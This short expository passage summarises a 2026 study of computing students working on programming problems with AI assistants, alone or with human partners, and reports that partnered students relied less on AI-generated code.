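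People who leave the details of a task to an AI can fail to learn the skill they are practising. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, had 20 computing students solve programming problems in three ways: alone with an AI assistant, with a fellow student and one shared assistant, and with a fellow student and separate assistants. The human partners were fellow learners, so the study doesn't show how an AI compares with a trained tutor. Students used less AI-generated code when they had a human partner, especially when the two shared an assistant. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because their partner could see what they asked it, and that they felt they should understand a suggestion before pasting it in.
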